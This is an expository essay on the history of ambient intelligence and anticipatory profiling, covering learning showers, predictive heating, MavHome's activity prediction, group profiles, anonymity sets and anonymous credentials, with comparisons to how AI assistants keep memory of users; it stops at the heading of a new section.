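# Anticipatory Profiling in Ambient Intelligence and Preference Inference in AI Assistants

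## What ambient intelligence was, and how today's assistants remember users

Ambient intelligence is a plan from the late 1990s for homes, hotels, cars and streets that serve people without being told to. Networked devices, small enough to hide in walls and clothing, would sense who was present, adapt to that person and act on their likely wishes. In *Into Ambient Intelligence*, Aarts and Encarnação define it as electronic environments "sensitive and responsive to the presence of people", and expect it to arrive between 2010 and 2020. Anticipatory profiling is the part of the plan most relevant here. It means inferring a person's preferences from past behaviour so that a system can act before anyone asks.

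Those years have passed, and most homes do not work this way. Conversational AI assistants now learn what people want by talking with them. They answer questions, draft letters and carry out tasks in other software, and many keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next.

### From a speech to a European research programme

In *The AMI innovation narrative*, Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon trace the idea of ambient intelligence to June 1998, when Eli Zelkha and Brian Epstein gave a presentation at Philips, the Dutch electronics company. The Philips board had commissioned a series of workshops on the future of consumer devices. Zelkha and Epstein's team also drafted a speech for Philips executive Roel Pieper to give that month at the Digital Living Room, a California conference that Microsoft (1998) expected more than 250 industry executives to attend.

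The draft *Script for Digital Living Room Conference Keynote* (1998) bases its argument on how much attention different human needs take. Writing a letter takes a lot, because nobody can predict what the writer will say. Walking on a flat road takes very little, and blood circulation takes none. The body meets its most regular and predictable needs without thought, and the draft proposes that machines do the same. Personal computers and video recorders made people spell out every step, even for things they wanted every day, so the draft argues that technology should move from "an explicit, instructional model to an implicit, anticipatory one". Philips had learnt this from the failure of its voice-operated remote control, which let people program a video recorder by speaking the channel, start time and end time. The remote helped nobody, because people did not want to program a recorder at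 all; they wanted to say "Record me Seinfeld tonight".

The idea of putting computers in everything predated 1998. Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had described it as "ubiquitous computing" in 1991. Another draft, *Script for Digital Living Room speech*, explains how ambient intelligence differed. Its aim was to meet needs without instructions, and it was even better if a smart material could do that without a computer.

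ISTAG, a group that advised the European Commission on information technology, took up the idea in 1999. Burgelman recalls in *Slow food, slow growth, slow ICT* that European policy makers wanted a vision of their own that went beyond the American talk of infrastructure. In 2000 ISTAG commissioned a set of stories about daily life ten years later. A Philips executive chaired the working group, and some 35 experts took part. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) presented the results.

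In one story, a business traveller named Maria enters a hotel room that takes on her "personality", setting her preferred temperature and lighting and offering a choice of her music. In another, Carmen is walking to work when a device she wears alerts her that a wine she has marked as a favourite is on promotion, and she adds it to her shopping. The closest to a present-day assistant is the "Digital Me" worn by Dimitrios, which learns about him from his interactions and answers his calls in a copy of his voice. He set it up himself and meant to update the settings from time to time, but never did. While he drinks his coffee, it stalls his wife on the phone. It also helps a stranger who has left his heart medicine at home. Because Dimitrios takes the same drug, the device sends the stranger a list of nearby pharmacies, without revealing Dimitrios's name.

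Ducatel and colleagues said these were plausible futures, not predictions. Their conditions were that ordinary people be able to control the technology, with an off-switch within reach, and that researchers study privacy and control in advance.

ISTAG advised the Commission to use the vision to launch the information-technology part of its next research programme. CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6* puts the budget for that part at 3.6 billion euros, and Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon give 3.7 billion over four years. Both figures cover European electronics and materials research in general, not just ambient intelligence.

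### The defining features

The 1998 speech listed four features: embedded, personalised, adaptive and anticipatory. A few years later, *Ambient Intelligence research in HomeLab*, by the Philips researcher de Ruyter, added a fifth, awareness of context. In 2009, Schuurman, Moelaert El-Hadidy and colleagues published *Ambient Intelligence*, a study for the Rathenau Institute, the Dutch technology-assessment body. It treats the five features as levels, each building on the one before, and illustrates them with examples from health care.

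| Feature | What it means | Example from health care |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded | Many devices, out of sight, throughout the surroundings | Sensors in sports shoes that report distance and calories |
| Context-aware | The devices register the situation they are in | A body sensor that warns a heart patient who climbs too high in the mountains |
| Personalised | The devices recognise a person and fit that person's needs | A sensor that advises someone on a diet whether to eat a certain food |
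| Adaptive | The devices change as the person and the surroundings change | Equipment that gives a patient a drug when the situation demands it |
| Anticipatory | The devices act on a person's desires without the person having to think about them | A plaster that measures ultraviolet light and warns the wearer who risks sunburn |

Anticipation is the most demanding of these, and according to Schuurman and colleagues, moving towards it depends on increasingly detailed personal profiles. Their own example, a plaster that warns of sunburn, requires information about skin and sunlight but almost nothing else about its wearer. Philips, however, envisioned anticipating desires, which differ from person to person in ways that no sensor can measure directly.

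### How much of it exists

In 2002, Philips opened HomeLab, a laboratory in the form of a house, where researchers watched through hidden cameras as people used prototypes. A companion laboratory had a shop window that tracked the eyes of passers-by and displayed the shoes they were looking at. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon visited it and reported that shoppers had found the projection uncomfortably large, that the equipment could not tell whose eyes to follow when two people stood at the window together, and that people do not necessarily want what they look at. They conclude that the intelligence promised by the programme as a whole "largely failed", partly because nobody had settled what "intelligence" meant and partly because it proved so hard to find out what people want.

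Researchers closer to the field said much the same, but more gently. FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, wrote in its *Report on Actual and Possible Profiling Techniques* (2005) that ambient intelligence obviously did not exist yet, although retailers such as Amazon already profiled their customers. Five years later, José, Rodrigues and Otero argued in *Ambient Intelligence* that after a decade of research, the founding vision should no longer set the research agenda.

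Some of the hardware has arrived. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) reports that 70% of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 used an internet-connected device in 2024. The most common were televisions (58%) and wearables such as smartwatches (30%). Far fewer people had the equipment of an intelligent home: 14% used a connected system to manage energy, 13% a smart appliance and 12% a connected security device. Euronews (2025), citing the same statistics, gives 16% for smart speakers with a virtual assistant. These figures include devices that learn nothing about their owners, so the share of people who live with an anticipatory device must be smaller.

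Among people who had never used a connected device, 41% told Eurostat they had no need for one, and only 8% gave privacy as a reason. The first figure fits poorly with the vision of ambient intelligence, which began from unmet needs.

### What an assistant has to go on

A large language model is a program that has learnt, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. In the process, it also learns many facts and how to carry on a conversation. An assistant is a conversational system built on such a model, whether or not it can act in other software, and the provider is the company that runs the assistant and its servers. Philips had earlier tried the conversational approach that today's assistants use. It built a television that understood natural speech and talked back, but its test users disliked it, and several of them said, "I want to command it like a dog, not another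 person."

An assistant draws on two sources of knowledge when it answers. Anthropic, which provides the assistant Claude, explains in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that training leaves knowledge in the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This first source covers the world in general and seldom includes anything about the particular user.

Everything else has to be in the context window, the text a model reads as it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and includes the answer in it, since the model reads its own words as it writes. Providers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the recent models listed in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* have a window of a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the company's rate of 500 pages per 200,000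 tokens. The window holds the user's messages, the assistant's earlier replies, any documents, and material that the provider's software adds before the user types anything. The software sends all of this through the model again at every turn. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software has the model write a summary, which replaces the original and may lose details.

None of this carries over by itself to a new conversation, which starts with a fresh window. Memory consists of notes or past conversations that an assistant keeps and feeds into later conversations. Without it, the assistant would have no information about a user's earlier conversations, even after two years of use. In an example from Anthropic, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the assistant writes it down. When the user opens a new conversation on Thursday, the software puts the note into the window ahead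 of the first message. The model's parameters are the same on both days, and the only difference is a few more lines of text in the window. Memory of this sort is therefore an ordinary record, which somebody could in principle inspect, correct or delete.

### Profile, preference and inference

A profile is a stored set of linked statements or values that represents a person or a group. For the smart home, FIDIS described a user's profile as some form of identity together with the user's inferred needs and preferences. Such a profile may not contain what the person wants, and a prototype from the 1998 speech shows why.

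Philips researchers built Double Agent, a system that chose and recorded television programmes. It relied partly on preferences viewers had stated, such as "no sports", and partly on guesses based on what they watched. A small animated creature on the screen represented each recording. It was lively if the programme was likely to interest the viewer and sluggish if it was not. In an early version, the creature also looked more tired each day its programme went unwatched. The researchers found that people were watching programmes because they felt sorry for the creature.

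Suppose a viewer sits through a documentary for that reason. The system observes that she watched it and concludes that she likes documentaries. This is an inference, meaning a conclusion about a user that the user did not state. The system stores it in her profile next to "no sports", which is not an inference because she said it herself. Her preference, meaning what she actually wants, had little to do with documentaries in this case, so the inference is wrong even though the record of her viewing is accurate.

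Asking her would help only up to a point. The drafters of the speech remarked that what people say they like to watch is not always what they really like. An assistant can make both kinds of error, since it uses people's statements as well as their behaviour. Its memory is a profile in the sense used here as soon as it holds a few linked notes about one person, even if the provider calls it something else.

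### Two expectations about personal data

Ambient intelligence and AI assistants share the problem of having to know people in order to serve them. Two opposed expectations about what this entails recur in the ambient intelligence literature, and a single FIDIS report contains both. The first is that personalisation needs a growing file on each person. On this view, an intelligent environment requires "a never-ending stream of personal data", and the more useful information it receives, the better it can fit its services to the individual. The second is that personalisation can work without anyone else holding such a file, because people can carry their profiles on their own devices and release only the preferences that a service needs.

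The 1998 speech set out the principle that devices in a home should share what they learn about its occupants with one another but with nobody else on the network, and that the consumer should control that knowledge. The drafters did not explain how to achieve this. Later researchers worked out designs that might do it, with showers, shop windows and hotel rooms in mind. The question is whether those designs can guide the builders of assistants that people talk to.

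## Inferring preferences from past behaviour

A system needs a profile before anyone can decide where to keep it. In its 2005 report, FIDIS divided the work of building one into four steps:

1. The system collects and records data about a person and the surroundings.
2. It infers what the person prefers.
3. It adjusts the surroundings to match.
4. It updates the stored profile, ready for the next round.

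Then the steps repeat. A hotel room could also follow a list of wishes the guest filled in beforehand, but FIDIS seriously doubted that such a room should count as intelligent, because it learns nothing.

### A shower that learns

FIDIS illustrates the loop with a household of four who share a shower that recognises each of them by fingerprint. A new user gets water at 26 degrees Celsius. One family member likes it at about 18, and after three showers the software makes 18 his default. During a cold winter he turns the temperature up to 24, and the software changes his default to 24.

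FIDIS gives no formula for this, but a simple running average does something similar. It sets the new default halfway between the old default and the temperature of the latest shower.

| Shower | Temperature he chooses | New default |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 26 |
| 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 19 |
| 4, in the cold winter | 24 | 21.5 |

Each of the first three showers halves the distance between the default and 18, so the software gets close quickly, and it has to store only one number. After the winter shower that number is 21.5, a temperature he has never chosen.

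Perhaps he has stopped liking cold water for good, so he will want 24 tomorrow and 21.5 is too cold. Or perhaps it was just a freezing morning, and he will want 18 again once the weather turns, so 21.5 is too warm. The stored number is the same either way, so only later showers can distinguish a changed taste from a changed situation. If he keeps choosing 24, the default rises to 22.75 and then to about 23.4. If he goes back to 18, it falls to 19.75 and then to about 18.9.

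Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Giving the latest shower full weight reproduces the jump to 24 in FIDIS's example, but the system then responds to a one-off choice as quickly as to a real change in taste. If the latest shower gets very little weight, the system ignores one-offs but is slow to adapt to a real change.

FIDIS suggests building the profile by situation, since a person may want much colder water after a game of tennis than in the evening. If he alternates between showers at 18 degrees after tennis and 24 in the evening, the running average ends up swinging between 22 and 20. It offers him 22 after tennis and 20 in the evening, so it is four degrees out every time, however long he lives there. Keeping a separate average for each situation would fix this.

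The fix requires data from outside the bathroom to show whether he has been playing tennis, and each average is based on only half as many showers. It also works only for situations that a sensor can detect. FIDIS accepted the need for more data and wanted ambient systems to profile both the person and their context, including the temperature of the room, the light and who else was there.

The loop's third step creates another weakness. Suppose he gets in at 21.5, finds it tolerable and leaves the dial alone. The software records a shower at 21.5 as evidence of his preference, even though it set that temperature itself. Averaging this with the old default gives 21.5 again.

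### Heating a house before anyone comes home

A decade before the FIDIS report, researchers in Colorado were working with a real house meant to program itself by observing its residents. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier describe its heating controller in *The Neurothermostat*. A house warms up slowly, so the controller has to predict when the resident will return and start the furnace before then.

Every ten minutes, the controller decides whether the furnace should be on or off. It estimates the cost of each of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve on-or-off decisions over the next two hours, then carries out the first decision in the cheapest sequence.

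The cost is the price of the fuel plus the resident's discomfort, which the researchers called "misery" and also expressed in dollars. To get a figure, they asked how many hours of work a person would lose by spending a whole day in a house five degrees colder than they like, and multiplied that by the person's hourly wage. Misery is zero when nobody is home or when the temperature is within one degree of the preferred one. Beyond that margin it grows with the square of the difference:

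misery over ten minutes = wage × hours lost × (10 / 1,440) × (degrees beyond the margin)² / 25

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. At the assumed wage of $28 an hour, and with one lost hour, ten minutes of discomfort comes to about 3 cents if the resident is home and the house is three degrees too cold. Running the furnace for ten minutes costs about 12 cents. Heating isn't worth it for those ten minutes alone, but it may be if the warmth lasts, so the controller adds up both costs over two hours.

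To predict when the resident would be home, Mozer and colleagues combined a timetable of past comings and goings with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They tested this predictor on artificial schedules against a baseline that assumed the resident would stay in if in and stay out if out. The predictor made 2% as much error as the baseline on a completely regular schedule and 74% as much on the most irregular one. People who heard about the project often told the researchers that their own lives were far too irregular to predict. These figures suggest they were partly right, since irregular lives are harder to predict but still have some pattern to use.

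The researchers then used eight months of real records from the house's single resident. They trained the predictor on five months of records and tested it on the next month, and did this three times. They also compared the controller with three ordinary ways of running a furnace.

| Heating policy | Daily cost if comfort counts for little | Daily cost if comfort counts for a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prediction | $6.77 | $7.05 |
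| Constant 22.5 degrees | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Full heat only when someone is home | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer based on usual working hours | $8.12 | $9.74 |

In both columns, the total for prediction was about a tenth lower than for the best alternative. These totals include the resident's discomfort, so they don't show that the gas bill went down. Mozer and colleagues point out that anyone who only wants a lower bill can turn the furnace off. The resident's comings and goings were real, but the researchers simulated everything else, including the house, the weather and the resident's reactions to the cold.

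The experiment also fixed the preferred temperature at 22.5 degrees, while in the real house the resident set it on a control panel. In both cases the controller was given the preferred temperature and used past behaviour only to predict when he would be home. The experiment is good evidence that a house can predict behaviour well enough to be useful, but it provides very little evidence about inferring preferences.

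Later studies tested predictive heating and cooling in occupied houses. Purdue University's *Let go of the thermostat* describes a 40-day winter test in which an algorithm predicted when each room would need heat, while the residents could still change the settings. The house used 19% less energy than over a comparable period. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) reports four field tests in an occupied house. Together with an earlier heating study of the same house, it estimates savings of 22–31% of yearly energy costs.

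### Predicting the next switch

MavHome, a project at the University of Texas at Arlington, came closer to what Philips had meant by anticipation. It aimed to do things for people just before they did them themselves. The researchers equipped an office, the MavLab, and a student apartment, the MavPad, with sensors and remotely controlled lights and appliances. Youngblood, Cook and Holder's *Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments* acknowledges the "big assumption" that people are creatures of habit and that their habits show up in sensor data. The researchers also designed the system for one known inhabitant.

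A program called Active LeZi predicted the next action. Cook explains in *Health Monitoring and Assistance to Support Aging in Place* that it comes from text compression. Compression programs shrink files by finding recurring strings, and a program that can find these strings can also predict how one will continue. Active LeZi treats each action in the home as a letter and cuts the history into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase. In Cook's example, a history that begins aaababbbbba becomes a, aa, b, ab, bb, bba.

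The program stores the phrases in a branching tree, with a count of how often each has occurred. It combines the counts of what has followed the latest action, the latest two actions and longer runs to calculate a probability for every possible next action. Longer runs help because what follows an action can depend on what came before it. A resident may usually switch on the hall lamp after opening the front door, but not if they have just put the kettle on and are only fetching the post.

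Active LeZi's accuracy depended on the data. Cook reports 86% on artificial data made up of six routines with 20% noise. On a month of real data from six students in the MavLab, accuracy was 30%, which was still better than the other methods. Performance rose by 14% when the program made predictions only during a known routine. *Data Mining for Hierarchical Model Creation* (Youngblood and Cook, 2007) reports a later test in which Active LeZi reached 99.99% on the lab data it had trained on, but no more than 56% on new data. The higher figure mostly shows that the program had memorised its training data. In the apartment, accuracy stayed between 40% and 60%.

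With so many possible actions, 56% is far better than chance, but a house that acted on every guess would be wrong nearly half the time. The full MavHome system was more selective. One component searched the history for recurring sequences and grouped them into larger routines, such as arriving at the office and going to a desk. Another used those routines and Active LeZi's guesses to learn by trial and error when to act, receiving a penalty whenever the resident immediately undid its action. A third checked each action against safety limits and the resident's standing orders, such as never turning off the night light.

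Youngblood and Cook measured success by how much less often people had to operate the lights. On an average day, the apartment's motion sensors and lights produced about 10,310 events, 18 of which came from somebody using a light. Acting on Active LeZi's predictions alone reduced the 18 to 17. A model of the resident's behaviour without the larger routines reduced it to 12, and the full system reduced it to 5. The results for the lab were similar, with reductions of 9.7%, 38.3% and 76%. For a different tenant, whose days varied more, the full system needed seven weeks of training data and achieved a 60% reduction.

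These are good results for switching lights, but they count how often somebody touches a switch, which is only a rough guide to whether the house is doing what that person wants. The count can't distinguish a happy resident from one who has given up correcting the house. Youngblood and Cook saw this problem when they let the learned policy run the apartment with its resident in it. He was mostly satisfied, but he didn't always undo the apartment's mistakes, and over time his daily activities changed somewhat to fit the model.

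### Personal and group profiles

Both of these systems learned from the people they served. FIDIS calls this personalised profiling and considers it most typical of ambient intelligence, but it also describes group profiling. A group profile is a pattern found across many people and applied to someone who appears to belong to the group. To apply one, FIDIS notes, a system only has to place a person in the group, not single them out from everyone else. It can therefore use a group profile on someone whose name it doesn't have or whom it has never observed. The shower's first setting of 26 degrees might come from such a profile.

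FIDIS distinguishes distributive from non-distributive profiles in its earlier report on profiling practices. A distributive profile holds for every member of the group. For example, "over 60" is true of everyone in a club that admits only people over 60. A non-distributive profile is true of the group but false of many of its members.

Suppose a hotel has hosted ten members of a tennis club, six of whom like their showers at 18 degrees and four at 28. Their average preference is 22 degrees, which none of them wants. If the hotel had set every shower to 22, the water would have been four degrees too warm for six guests and six degrees too cold for the other four. If it had used the most popular temperature, 18, the water would have been exactly right for six guests and ten degrees too cold for the rest.

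An eleventh member now checks in. Surveying a thousand more people from tennis clubs would give the hotel a more precise average, but it wouldn't reveal which temperature this guest likes, because members' preferences really do differ. The hotel has to ask her or see what she does.

A group profile is still a reasonable place to start. If the eleventh guest likes 28 degrees and the shower starts at 22, the running average described earlier moves to 25, then 26.5, then 27.25, which is within a degree of her preference after three showers. This works because she can feel the water and reach the dial. If the hotel used the profile to decide which offers to send her, she would never find out about the ones it left out, so she couldn't correct its mistakes.

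Personal profiles can go wrong in the same way, by averaging across one person's different occasions rather than across different people. If a man showers at 18 degrees after tennis and at 24 degrees in the evening, his average is 21 degrees, which he uses on neither occasion.

### The gap between behaviour and preference

FIDIS expected intelligent surroundings to seem to know people's preferences "before they have surfaced in consciousness". This assumes that patterns in people's behaviour reveal what they want, which is often true. For example, someone who has turned the water down to 18 degrees three times in a row almost certainly likes it cooler than 26. But the inference fails in several common situations.

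Habit is the most obvious reason that past behaviour can be a poor guide to preference, because these systems look for habits. MavHome's pattern finder ranked each sequence of actions by how much shorter the record of the resident's actions would be if a short label replaced every occurrence. Frequent, long and regular sequences ranked highest. A trip to the fridge every night at eleven would rank high, but a phone call to a sister that the resident means to make and keeps putting off would never appear. Frequent actions are easy to automate, but people do many things every day that they don't much care about.

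People also act under constraint. Someone who keeps the house at 17 degrees because she can't afford more will get a profile that lists 17 as her preference. The Colorado formula has a similar problem because it multiplies misery by the resident's wage. At $28 an hour, ten minutes at three degrees too cold counts as about 3 cents. At $14 an hour it counts as half that, so the controller will be slower to heat the lower-paid person's house, even though that person is just as cold. The researchers wanted a natural way to put comfort and fuel in the same currency, and their formula is defensible as a guide to what a household can afford, but not as a measure of what somebody wants.

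Most homes have more than one person in them. FIDIS gives the example of a family with one television and suggests merging the profiles of the people present, with priorities to settle conflicts. Merging can produce an average, as it did for the tennis club. If one person likes the living room at 18 degrees and another at 24, both get 21. If the system uses priorities, somebody, perhaps the manufacturer, has to decide whose wishes come first. Before it can do either, the system has to work out who did what. A fingerprint reader solves that problem for a shower. MavHome's motion sensors could locate a single person with 95% accuracy, but Youngblood and colleagues wrote that studying several people at once would take additional technology. This may partly explain why the month of data from six students was so hard to predict.

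The hardest case is a want that the person would disown. A man may watch television until two every morning and wish he didn't. A system can correctly predict that he will watch tonight, but if it switches the television on for him at eleven, it follows his habit against what he would say he wants. More data and better prediction would correct the tennis player's profile, but they wouldn't help this man because his is already accurate. The Colorado and MavHome experiments wouldn't have detected the problem either, since they measured dollars and switch use.

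FIDIS also asked what good it does for a coffee machine to know which coffee someone wants, other than saving them the trouble of raising an arm, and whether getting things without moving might be bad for public health. Raising an arm does give people a moment to change their minds. A house that acts before people are aware of what they want takes that moment away, which is one source of the later worry that such comfort becomes a cage.

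### How much correction can repair

Supporters of these systems have a good reply to much of this. An inference doesn't have to be right the first time if the person can correct it, and the fourth step of the loop is meant to take in corrections. Most mistakes are also minor. If a lamp comes on at the wrong moment, its owner can switch it off.

When a resident undid one of MavHome's actions, the software added two alternatives to its model at that point, either doing nothing or doing what the resident had done instead, such as switching on a different lamp. It learned from further experience which to use. Youngblood and Cook also ran a year-long simulation with a virtual resident and replaced two of his routines with new ones after six months. The system's performance fell by 4.5% in a week, which triggered a fresh start, and retraining took five weeks. The system had cut manual operations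 by 69.9% before the change. Afterwards it cut them by 64.2%, less than before because the new routines were more complicated. Software of this kind can therefore adapt to new routines if it gets feedback and if a few weeks of poorer performance are acceptable.

The virtual resident followed the researchers' script, but the real one left some of the house's mistakes uncorrected. People have such a house to save effort, and correcting it takes effort, so the mistakes most likely to persist are those that seem slightly too minor to correct. The Colorado house relied even more on its resident's objections. According to Youngblood and colleagues, it occasionally tested him by changing how it ran things to save energy, and kept the change unless he counteracted it. This is an efficient way to find out what people will tolerate, but a resident who doesn't object may be asleep or may not have noticed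 the change.

Corrections are also behaviour, and they need interpreting like any other. Turning the shower up to 24 in winter was an ambiguous correction. In the MavPad, the living-room light typically took two seconds to come on after the resident walked in, and he sometimes got impatient and switched it on himself. A count of manual operations would record this as a failed prediction, even though the apartment was about to turn the light on as he wanted.

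People can settle some of these questions by saying what they want. An assistant that holds conversations can ask why someone made a choice, which a shower cannot do when someone turns its dial. Even in MavHome, a resident's standing order overrode whatever the system had learned from his behaviour. The man who watches television until two could forbid his house to switch it on after eleven, and that order would express a preference that no record of his evenings shows. But he would have to think of the order in advance and keep it up to date, which is the kind of programming that Philips had wanted to spare people and that Dimitrios, in the European scenarios, never got round to doing.

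## Personalising without a central profile

The Colorado house and MavHome each learned about a resident inside one building. People also spend time in offices, shops and hotels, where a system can start from nothing with every visitor or look them up in a shared database. In its 2005 report, FIDIS proposed that people instead carry their profiles with them and release a little at a time.

FIDIS wanted data to stay with its owner for two reasons. Fewer companies could then abuse it, and the owner could enter a new building without waiting for it to learn their preferences from scratch. ISTAG, the Commission's advisory group, had argued in 2003 that ambient intelligence could not come about piecemeal and needed coordinated resources across Europe, but FIDIS thought its designs suggested otherwise.

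### A profile that its owner carries

The centre of the design is what FIDIS called an identity management device, which needs enough storage and computing power to build a profile by itself. In 2005 that meant a pocket computer, and today a phone would do. It works like this:

1. The device records what its owner does and chooses.
2. When the owner comes to a service, the device works out which preferences that service needs.
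3. It sends those preferences, with no name or number that identifies the owner.
4. The service acts on them.
5. If the service observes anything new about the owner's behaviour, it sends this back, and the device updates its record.

FIDIS's example is an office coffee machine. When a woman who likes her coffee small and strong, with sugar and no milk, walks up to it, her device sends those four settings. The machine receives nothing that identifies her, so it cannot distinguish her from a colleague with the same taste. If she gives up sugar for a diet, the machine cannot connect her new order with her old ones.

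The company that runs the machine loses very little. It can still count cups and order the right amount of milk. It can't tell that a regular customer has stopped taking sugar and offer her a sweetener, but her own device could.

With this arrangement, the company does not need a file on her, but it could still make one. The machine has to read her order to make the coffee and measure any feedback before sending it back, so it could keep copies of both. FIDIS wanted a guarantee that service providers would not store such data, but no phone can enforce that. If she pays with a bank card, the payment also identifies her, even if her device has not revealed her name.

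Storing everything on one device also makes the device worth stealing. FIDIS warned that criminals could break into it or intercept its radio signals, and that a profile full of expensive restaurants would show them whose identity was worth stealing. It recommended using encryption and sending as little data as possible.

FIDIS intended the design for places that people have no particular reason to trust. It excluded the home because it assumed that a computer under the resident's control would manage the data there.

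### How many people look the same

Removing the name from an order protects the woman only if other people order the same thing. Her anonymity set is the group of people an observer can't tell apart from her, given what they have disclosed.

Suppose the machine offers three strengths and three sizes, with or without milk and with or without sugar. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. If 720 people use the machine, each combination has 20 people on average. Each yes-or-no setting the manufacturer adds, such as foam, a lid or a receipt, doubles the number of combinations.

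| What the device discloses | Combinations | Average number of people per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, size, milk and sugar | 36 | 20 |
| The same and one more yes-or-no preference | 72 | 10 |
| The same and three more | 288 | 2.5 |
| The same and ten more | 36,864 | 0.02 |

With ten extra preferences, about 98% of the 720 users would have a unique combination, assuming tastes are spread evenly. The order itself now works as an identifier, even though the device still sends none. This can happen even if none of the ten preferences is sensitive.

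Tastes are not spread evenly. If 200 of the 720 want the most popular coffee, each of them shares that preference with 199 others, while the only person who wants a large weak one with milk and sugar shares it with nobody. The design therefore gives the best protection to people with common tastes. It may give less to someone whose order reflects a medical diet, even though that person may have more reason to keep it private.

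People could be identified from records without names long before household appliances were connected. Efthymiou and Caire, in *Privacy Challenges in Ambient Intelligent Systems*, recount how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, compared it with medical records that had the names removed, and found the state governor's record. She estimated that postcode, gender and date of birth were probably enough to identify 87% of the US population.

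Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, a rule that each record must match at least k − 1 others in its identifying details. The original 36 combinations would satisfy the rule for k = 20 if each really had 20 people in it. Efthymiou and Caire point out that later research showed the rule does not protect against somebody with background knowledge. A colleague who knows that only one of the 20 comes in before eight can pick her out by the time of her order. And if all 20 avoid sugar because they have diabetes, the colleague learns about her health without picking her out.

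### Proving a fact without giving a name

The coffee machine can accept any preferences it receives, because someone who gives a false sugar preference affects only their own drink. If the machine gave free coffee to staff, though, visitors could set their phones to claim that they worked there. Requiring a staff card would prevent this, but it would also identify the cardholder each time they got a coffee.

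An anonymous credential is a signed statement about a person that the person can use without being recognised. FIDIS suggested it for opening doors and making small payments, and pointed to Idemix, a system from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya set out the mathematics in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*. They count a system as anonymous if nobody can link two transactions by the same user.

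Camenisch and Van Herreweghen (2002), in *Design and Implementation of the idemix Anonymous Credential System*, describe how this works. Each user has a master secret, a long number known to nobody else. For the free coffee, the steps would be as follows:

1. The woman registers with her employer under a pseudonym tied to her master secret. With any other organisation she uses a different pseudonym, and the organisations cannot tell that the two belong to the same person.
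2. The employer signs a statement that contains the pseudonym and the attribute "staff". This is the credential.
3. At the machine, her phone does not send the credential. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the machine that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The claim is that she holds a statement signed by the employer with "staff" in it, and that she knows the secret behind it.

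Every proof looks different, so the machine cannot connect today's coffee with yesterday's, even if its owner and the employer pool their records. If her credential gives her age as 55, she can also prove that she is over 18 without revealing her exact age.

The Zurich researchers demonstrated this with a subscription to the *New York Times* cartoons. The reader pays a bank by credit card and gets a single-use credential worth ten dollars. She exchanges it at a news kiosk for a subscription credential, and the newspaper shows the cartoons to anyone who can prove they have one. The bank knows who paid, but neither it nor the newspaper can find out which cartoons she looks at.

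Complete anonymity worries people who have to deal with fraud, so Idemix included an optional way to lift it. The user encrypts her pseudonym so that only an agreed third party can read it, and specifies when that party may do so. Camenisch and Van Herreweghen let the third party judge whether the condition had been met, so the anonymity of a user who agrees to this depends on that party being honest and careful.

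FIDIS expected anonymous credentials to require too much computation for many ambient settings. Measurements from the time support this, although performance improved quickly.

| Year | Hardware | Time to show a credential |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Laptop | About 8 seconds, or 25 with every option switched on |
| 2007 | Smart card | 450 seconds |
| 2008 | Simple 8-bit chip | 133.5 seconds |
| 2009 | Smart card | 7.4 to 16.5 seconds, depending on key length |
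| 2024 | Phone | 1.2 seconds |

The laptop figures are from Camenisch and Van Herreweghen. The next three rows are from *Anonymous Credentials on a Standard Java Card* (2009), by Bichsel, Camenisch and colleagues. They had 750 bytes of working memory for most of their data and had to repurpose the card's built-in encryption functions to do the arithmetic. Their improvement was larger than it looks from the times, because the two earlier attempts used shorter keys, carried out only part of the proof and relied on the card reader for help. The phone figure is from *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), which uses a different scheme.

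Much of the computation comes from making a credential reusable. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) describes single-use credentials as the alternative, which take less computing but require the user to keep going online for new ones. The difference still mattered on small connected devices when *I2PA, U-prove, and Idemix* (2019) compared three schemes and found Idemix by far the slowest.

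Anonymous credentials are now fast enough to use on phones, but adoption has been slow. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* attributes this to the changes that earlier schemes required. Governments and other issuers would have had to replace their systems, and phone makers would have had to update the secure chips in every handset. The paper's 2024 scheme works with ECDSA, a type of signature that issuers and phone makers already use.

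The credentials that did spread are much simpler than Idemix. A cryptographer's primer, *Anonymous credentials*, explains Privacy Pass, which lets people prove to a website that they are not bots. The user's device picks a random serial number, and an issuer signs it without being able to see it. The website checks the signature and confirms that the number has not been used before. Apple, Google and the network company Cloudflare all use versions of this, and the primer estimates that billions of people rely on it every day, mostly without knowing. But the token proves only that its holder has one, and carries no information about preferences.

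More detailed credentials have been harder to introduce, even where the law favours them. The EU is introducing a digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold documents such as driving licences. Moro (2026) writes that its technical framework defaults to formats that let people choose which details to show but do not make their transactions truly unlinkable. The cryptographer Lehmann explains in a set of slides that the wallet gets a batch of single-use credentials, so two websites cannot match up a person's visits. The issuer and a website can still do so by comparing records, and Lehmann concludes that this falls short of the EU's own identity regulation. The wallet is also late, and a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) expects practically no country to meet the deadline of 24 December 2026.

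Even a perfect anonymous credential hides only the user's name. If the woman proves anonymously that she is on the staff and then sends 14 coffee preferences, the preferences still identify her. Camenisch and Van Herreweghen similarly warned that a proof is not anonymous if it arrives from a network address that belongs to one person.

### Learning from many people without collecting their data

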